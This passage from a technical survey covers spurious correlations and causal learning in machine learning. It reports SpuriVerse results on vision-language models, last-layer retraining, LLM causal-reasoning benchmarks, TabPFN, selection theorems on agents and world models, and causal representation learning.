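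The researchers could not inspect the training data of these models, so they started from questions that a model had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then screened the errors for ones that a spurious correlation might explain, and people checked its suggestions, leaving 194. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

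The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 kinds of misleading cue, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones. Some cues mislead because they usually occur with something else, as when ski poles suggest that a person who is walking is skiing. Others are large or central objects that lead models to answer about them instead of the object in the question. The table shows six of the fifteen models tested.

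| Model | Original images with a misleading cue | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

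Every model did worse than chance on the original images, but the choice of questions exaggerates this. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o had already failed, and other models probably share many of its errors. The ordinary set also contains different questions, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. The synthetic images are a fairer test, and OpenAI's o3 still answered only half of those questions correctly, even though it was not used to choose them.

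Warning the models helped somewhat. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42% when the prompt told it to describe possible spurious features before answering and not to rely on them. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on some kinds of cue and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading cue | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading cue | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
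|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. The large losses on ordinary questions suggest that the models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, since the obvious answer was wrong in every synthetic example. Each test also used only about 25 original images.

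Fine-tuning the Llama model on synthetic images raises its accuracy by 38 points on questions with a misleading cue and lowers it by 17 points on ordinary ones, so overall accuracy improves only if more than about 30% of questions contain such a cue. The threshold for the Qwen model is about 24%. The researchers traced only 194 of 55,911 answers in the source benchmarks to misleading cues, although the screening may have missed many.

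### Newer models and how often cues mislead

The models tested in SpuriVerse are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores do not show how current models would do. There is less evidence on newer models. An example in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the error still occurs, though not how often. Gemini-3-Pro reported a teddy bear in a picture of a bedroom that had none, while the smaller Gemini-3-Flash answered correctly.

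Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much 40 publicly downloadable models rely on the surrounding scene when judging whether an object is present. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. They then asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The difference between the two error rates is the model's reliance on the scene. A model that answers "yes" to everything would fail both questions, so the second question helps separate that tendency from reliance on the scene.

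Across 18 of the models, those that made the fewest errors on questions about random objects did not generally make the fewest false reports of objects that the scene suggested. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15. A standard leaderboard could therefore lead an inspector to choose a model that reports safety equipment wherever it would normally be, whether or not it is there.

The researchers predict a model's error in a new environment as

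source error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

In a hypothetical example, model A has a source error of 10% and a reliance of 0.4, while model B has a source error of 15% and a reliance of 0.1. Model A makes fewer errors if the cue misleads on fewer than one question in six. With several cues, the formula adds, for each cue, the model's reliance on it times the fraction of questions on which the cue misleads.

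In prespecified tests on new images where 80% of questions were misleading, choosing by this score reduced the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% for two image collections. For a third collection it did not help as predicted. The method also requires 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the detector that estimates how often the cue misleads. The study included no closed models from the leading companies, but among the models it tested, reliance on scene context persisted in 2026 and varied widely between those with similar ordinary accuracy.

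### Stable features that the last layer ignores

A model that classifies animals by their background may still have learned to recognise the animals themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used ERM to train networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

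| Background matches bird in training | Test pictures with backgrounds | Test pictures on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It failed badly when the background was misleading, but on images with no background it classified the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

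The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers and fits new weights for the last one, using a small dataset in which the spurious correlation is absent. The two-weight model of cows and camels shows why refitting the last layer can be enough. Gradient descent gave shape a weight of 0.1 and background a weight of 0.3. If the new data include cows on sand and camels on grass, only a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background fits every picture. For large networks, the retraining took minutes on a single processor, and the method matched or beat the best existing methods on common benchmarks of spurious correlation.

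The Waterbirds networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which might be where they learned about birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was an easily distinguished handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a harder image that always determined the label. When the top half also matched the label in every training image, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group. Yet a simple classifier fitted to their features could accurately identify the bottom image when it showed other digits or clothing. It did much less well with cars and trucks, unless the top half occasionally failed to match the label in training. A stable feature can therefore be lost if it is hard enough to learn and adds no information beyond an easier feature in the training data.

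*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that useful features sometimes disappear before the last layer, and that selecting features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) concluded that last-layer retraining works mainly because the dataset used for retraining has better group balance. It also noted that there is no substantial theoretical explanation of why networks learn both useful and spurious features.

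IRM tries to learn a stable representation, but in these results ERM has often learned one already, and the remaining problem is choosing how to weight its features. As with group DRO, the modeller still needs to know which correlation is spurious, in this case to collect balanced data. After retraining, a model would still rely on an unknown cue in a hospital's X-rays if the new data contained it too.

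### Causal facts in text

The text used to train language models includes statements about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is usually repeating such statements. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by studying how the two vary on mountains, or by reading that it does. The paper conjectures that language models learn in the second way, from correlations between written causal facts, without having a causal model of the things described.

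Separating the two possibilities requires different tests. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which was the cause. Their best method was right for 97% of the pairs, well ahead of algorithms that analyse the numerical data. This is impressive as recall, but anyone who has read enough could answer from the names alone.

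Researchers test inference by removing the familiar names. Suppose A and B are uncorrelated, each is correlated with C, and there are no hidden variables, loops or effects that happen to cancel out. If C caused either variable, or lay on a path from one to the other, A and B would be correlated. C must therefore be an effect of both. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a large set of such problems in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* and tested seventeen models, which scored close to chance. Fine-tuning raised the scores, but most of the improvement vanished when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions, so the fine-tuned models also failed under distribution shift.

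*CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on yes-or-no questions, each from one of Pearl's three levels of causation. Each question comes with a story that describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words. Some of the stories use invented words or contradict common sense, so that models cannot rely on recalled facts. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, and 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a formal solution.

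These earlier scores are not limits on later systems. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reported that models trained to reason at length before answering did substantially better at inferring causes from correlations. Such problems have a known solution procedure, so a model that can reliably carry out long derivations should be able to solve them without having read about the variables.

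Even perfect scores on causal questions would not show that a model predicts well when the environment changes. A model might correctly explain that an umbrella does not cause rain and still label a photo of an umbrella as rainy, because answering a causal question and classifying an image may use different information. Pearl's doubts about language models concern causal reasoning, while SpuriVerse tests something closer to image classification.

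### Training on simulated causal models

For tables of numbers, researchers can create diverse training data instead of collecting it. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on a huge number of artificial tables, many of them generated from random structural causal models. For each table, the procedure picks one variable as the target, hides its value in some rows, and trains the network to predict the hidden values from the complete rows. Given a real table, the trained network predicts the missing values in a single pass, without further training.

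The causal models make the artificial tables resemble real ones, where some columns are causes of the target, some are effects and others are irrelevant. They do not make the network a causal predictor, because the complete rows and the hidden ones come from the same distribution, so the best strategy is to use every informative column. Given a large table from the original smoking example, an ideal network of this kind would make the same predictions as least squares, so it would fail in the same way at a clinic that stopped recording weights.

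*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changes the simulation to address this. A second causal model shifts the mechanisms of each artificial causal model over time, and the network has to predict later rows from earlier ones, so it can learn how past changes tend to continue. On 18 artificial and real datasets that changed over time, its average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best of the alternatives, which included ordinary TabPFN and ensembles of decision trees.

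The network receives no causal graph or list of stable features. If several years of records show the link between cancer and weight loss weakening, it can give weight loss less influence in the next year's predictions. How well it adapts depends on whether the simulated changes resemble the real one. It would handle a gradual change in screening better than a clinic that suddenly stops weighing its patients, unless the simulations include abrupt changes of that kind.

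## Whether generalising systems must learn causal models

Drift-Resilient TabPFN can adapt to some changes of mechanism without being given a causal graph. Perhaps any system that adapts well enough must have learned a causal model, whatever its training. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this under strong conditions in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

Their theorem is about agents. An agent here is anything that chooses a decision from the inputs it receives in order to achieve a high expected utility. Prediction is one case, in which the decision is the guess and the utility is minus the loss. The agent's rule for choosing is called its policy, and its regret in an environment is

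regret = expected utility of the best policy for that environment − expected utility of the agent's policy

A predictor can have low worst-case risk without having low regret. In the original smoking example, the causal predictor's error stays the same however the equation for weight loss changes, but in the original environment that error is 0.5 higher than the best predictor's, which is a regret of 0.5. An agent with low regret everywhere would have to use weight loss where it is informative and ignore it at the clinic that records zero for everyone. The theorem therefore concerns systems that adjust to each environment, not the fixed invariant predictors that IRM is designed to find.

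The agent receives a description of the shift so that it can make this adjustment. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot learn by trial and error on the new ward.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including all their common causes. It has three main conditions:

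- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
- The agent has low regret under all "local" interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The set also includes hiding some of the agent's inputs.

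For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, a zero-regret agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

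"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For instance, one variable might change only the spread of a second variable, when the best decision depends only on the second variable's average. No decision would then reveal the first variable's effect.

The model that the theorem requires includes the target's causes and any effects of the target that the agent uses as inputs, because these effects influence the agent's decision and so its utility. The theorem's shifts also include interventions on the target, which the minimax result excludes.

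### Reading a causal model from decisions

The proof relies on observing when the agent's decision changes as a shift gradually becomes stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people smoke, and that a disease affects 40% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers. An agent has no information about individual patients and must decide whether to treat them. Treatment has a payoff of 3 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and no treatment has a payoff of 0. Treating is therefore better when more than 25% of patients are ill.

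An observer knows the payoffs and can see what the agent decides under any shift, but does not know the risks. If everyone has to smoke, the agent treats. This reveals only that the risk for smokers is above 25%. The observer then considers mixtures in which a share q of patients have to smoke and the rest are cured. The agent stops treating when q falls below 0.625, so

0.625 × risk for smokers = 0.25

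and the risk must be 40%. When the agent's initial decision is not to treat, the observer can instead mix in an intervention that makes patients ill. The switch then occurs where q × risk + (1 − q) = 0.25.

| Environment (share q) | Intervention on the other patients | Value of q where the decision switches | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | Cured | 0.625 | 40% |
| Nobody smokes | Made ill | 0.833 | 10% |
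| No change | Made ill | 0.926 | 19% |

Changing whether people smoke changes their risk, so smoking causes the disease. The graph has no loops, so the disease does not cause smoking. An overall risk of 19% is possible only if 30% of people smoke. The observer has recovered the whole causal model from yes-or-no decisions about treatment.

A regret of up to 0.1 would make the switching points less precise. With smokers, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the observer could conclude only that their risk was between about 36% and 44%. The range for nonsmokers would be about 7% to 13%. The observer could still tell that smoking affects the risk, but not if the true risk for smokers were 12%.

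Richens and Everitt applied their algorithm to 1,000 randomly generated, simulated tasks of this size, with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, to measure how the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the regret.

### What the theorem implies about training

If low regret requires a causal model, the training data and any built-in assumptions must together determine one. Even a large labelled dataset from a single hospital would usually fit both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Without further assumptions, no training method could use such data to guarantee low regret under every shift. Unlabelled inputs from a place where an intervention has changed Y could help, because the distribution of X would change only if Y causes X.

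None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's best decisions under interventions are themselves information about interventions.

Richens and Everitt conclude that causal models are necessary for robust and general AI, but how much this matters in practice depends on how many shifts a system must handle. Under covariate shift alone, an accurate estimate of P(Y|X) is enough for good prediction, so good results on benchmarks with mild shifts are not evidence that a system has learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the model, but their theorems do not establish how much.

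The theorem also doesn't show that any existing system meets its conditions, and the vision-language models that failed on misleading cues in SpuriVerse evidently didn't meet them.

### Actions and goals

The original theorem does not cover agents whose decisions affect their surroundings, as a robot's do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent's policy is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

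In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent must learn to achieve many goals in a single environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. A world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities.

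Suppose that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability p to within

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07.

Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the times it is pressed. A robot has to press it ten times, but must first commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. The best choice is "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees the choice switch at 7 can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses and a switch at 70, the range would be 0.694 to 0.704. Choosing well for longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model.

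Agents that only need to achieve a goal on their next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal for such goals without containing any information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

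These world models contain less causal information than those in the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they generally do not determine whether X affects Y or Y affects X within a state. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. A system could therefore succeed at many tasks in one hospital by using an accurate world model that is not enough to predict what would happen at another.

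### Selection theorems in 2026

Researchers call such results selection theorems, because they show that agents selected for good performance, by training or evolution, must have a certain property. Several newer theorems weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. Agents that randomise still need a world model, but the model an observer can recover from them is less accurate. The result for random choices requires δ to be below one half.

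*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with one of low average regret, which is easier to measure. The proof treats goals as bets with two options. If the options have success rates of 80% and 20%, an agent that always chooses the worse one has a regret of 75%, the share of the achievable success rate that it loses. An agent with a regret of 15% on such bets must therefore choose the worse option 20% of the time. If the rates are 51% and 49%, even an agent that always chooses the worse option has a regret of only about 4%, so low regret on these bets is weak evidence that an agent can tell the options apart.

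Nayebi shows that when an agent sees only part of the environment, its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, but only where the tasks test that distinction. Nayebi also shows that even perfect recovery of the transition probabilities generally does not settle counterfactual questions, which is the same limit as in the earlier drug trial.

### Whether the agent has the model

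A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the title of the 2024 paper is misleading because "world model" describes an agent's internal structure, such as a component that represents the world and that the agent consults when choosing. The theorem establishes only that an observer with the right list of variables can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour. The post compares this to a classic theorem in economics, which derives a utility function from a person's choices between bets without implying that anything in the person's head calculates utility.

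This objection seems right. A huge table listing a nearly optimal decision for each shift would satisfy the theorem's condition, and one could read the switching points in the treatment example from it. But the table would contain no separate representation of smoking or disease. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own result. They prove that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

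The weaker conclusion still limits what any method can achieve without the causal information, because the table's maker would have needed that information to fill it in. The theorem does not predict what researchers will find inside a particular network.

Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network used its representation, but a hospital is harder to model than Othello, which has a small board and exact rules.

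The post also objects that the agent is given a description of the shift, whereas real agents have to detect a change through their senses, which are part of the world that has changed. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unknown shift is at least as hard, since an agent that can do so could cope with a described shift by ignoring the description. Their theorem therefore applies to such agents too. This leaves open how an agent could detect the shift, which may sometimes be impossible. In the treatment example, an agent given neither a description nor information about patients could not know whether everyone had started smoking.

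### Learning causal variables from raw data

All these theorems start from a given set of variables or states. Raw sensory inputs, such as pixels from a camera, do not usually come as well-defined variables that someone could intervene on (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024, *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*). Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables, and the causal relationships between them, from raw data.

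Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the example of a robot that sees images of a table with a red block and a blue block. The robot's model has to turn pixels into objects with positions and other properties, then determine how the objects affect one another. The variables are identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of data must agree about them. Researchers usually require identifiability only up to harmless differences, such as the order in which the models list the blocks or the units in which they measure position.

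Data from one environment are generally not enough. Let R and B be the positions of the red and blue blocks, measured from their averages. The red block pushes the blue one:

R ← noise

B ← R + noise

Both noise terms are normal with variance 1. The learner sees two sensor readings, each an unknown weighted sum of R and B. The difference R′ = B − R is the noise in the blue block's position. R′ has variance 1, and B equals R′ plus independent noise of variance 1, so R′ and B have exactly the same joint distribution as R and B. The learner therefore cannot determine whether the first variable is R or R′, however much data it collects from this environment.

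Two interventions remove the ambiguity. In one new environment, somebody moves the red block over a wider range, which raises its variance to 4. In another, somebody moves the blue block independently of the red one, also with variance 4. The table shows −2 times the logarithm of the probability density, leaving out constants.

| Environment | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original | R² + (B − R)² |
| Somebody moves the red block | R²/4 + (B − R)² |
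| Somebody moves the blue block | R² + B²/4 |

The learner can estimate each formula as a function of the sensor readings without knowing R or B. Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves ¾R², the square of a single weighted sum of the readings, which identifies R except for its sign and scale. Subtracting the third from the first does not leave a single square, so the learner can also tell which environment involved the block that does the pushing. In the third environment, the blue block's position, B, is the only weighted sum of the readings that is uncorrelated with R, so the learner can identify B, again except for its sign and scale.

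This identification result rests on several assumptions:

- There are two hidden variables, and the readings are linear combinations of them from which they could be recovered exactly.
- The noise is normal.
- Each new environment involves an intervention on exactly one variable, with a different variable in each.
- The intervention cuts the variable off from its previous causes, and moving the red block changes its variance.

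The last assumption is easy to violate. If someone only made the blue block's movements noisier while the red block still pushed it, the same subtraction would give the learner B − R, which is the noise, instead of B. The example also needs an intervention on each hidden variable, much as IRM can need more environments than there are unstable features.

Strong assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables can sometimes replace interventions. Kori and Russo cite a result by Kivva and colleagues that the variables can be recovered, except for their order, scale and starting point, if they follow a suitable mixture of distributions. But according to Gupta and colleagues, the assumptions behind identifiability often cannot be verified in real settings.

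### Beyond synthetic data

SaCRL, the method in Behnam and Wang's *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), tries to determine which of three kinds of causal graph produced the data and learns features that suit it. This is an easier goal than recovering every hidden variable. Identifying the right graph matters because the wrong constraint can make a model worse, as Veitch and colleagues found with text.

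| Causal graph | Constraint on the features |
|---|---|
| The target causes the inputs | The same distribution in every environment among cases with the same target value |
| The inputs cause the target, with a hidden common cause among the inputs | The same distribution of the target, given the features, in every environment |
| Some inputs cause the target and others are its effects, with a hidden common cause of the target and its effects | The same distribution of the features in every environment |

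SaCRL measures how badly the learned features violate each constraint and gradually puts more weight on the constraint that the features can satisfy while still predicting the target. This works only if the environments differ enough. If they were identical, any features would satisfy all three constraints, and the data would give no reason to prefer one graph over another. Behnam and Wang's argument that the three graphs cover every case also assumes that environments do not directly change the relationship between inputs and target, which is false when a clinic stops recording weights.

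The method recovered the correct graph on synthetic data and on semi-synthetic data from networks with a known structure. Behnam and Wang also report that on Colored MNIST it did better than methods with a fixed constraint, and that it achieved the best accuracy so far on PACS and two other DomainBed datasets of real images. These image results are evidence that the method learned useful features, but they can't confirm that it found the right causal graph, because there is no agreed graph to compare it with. DomainBed's history is also a reason to wait for independent comparisons with well-tuned ERM.

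The same problem affects causal representation learning more generally. Researchers can check recovered variables in a simulation, where they chose the true ones, but rarely in photographs or medical records. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on experiments that test whether a model correctly predicts the results of actions. A robot can push one block and check whether another moves as predicted, even if nobody knows the ideal set of variables. A model trained on stored X-rays can't be tested this way unless a hospital changes something and records the result.
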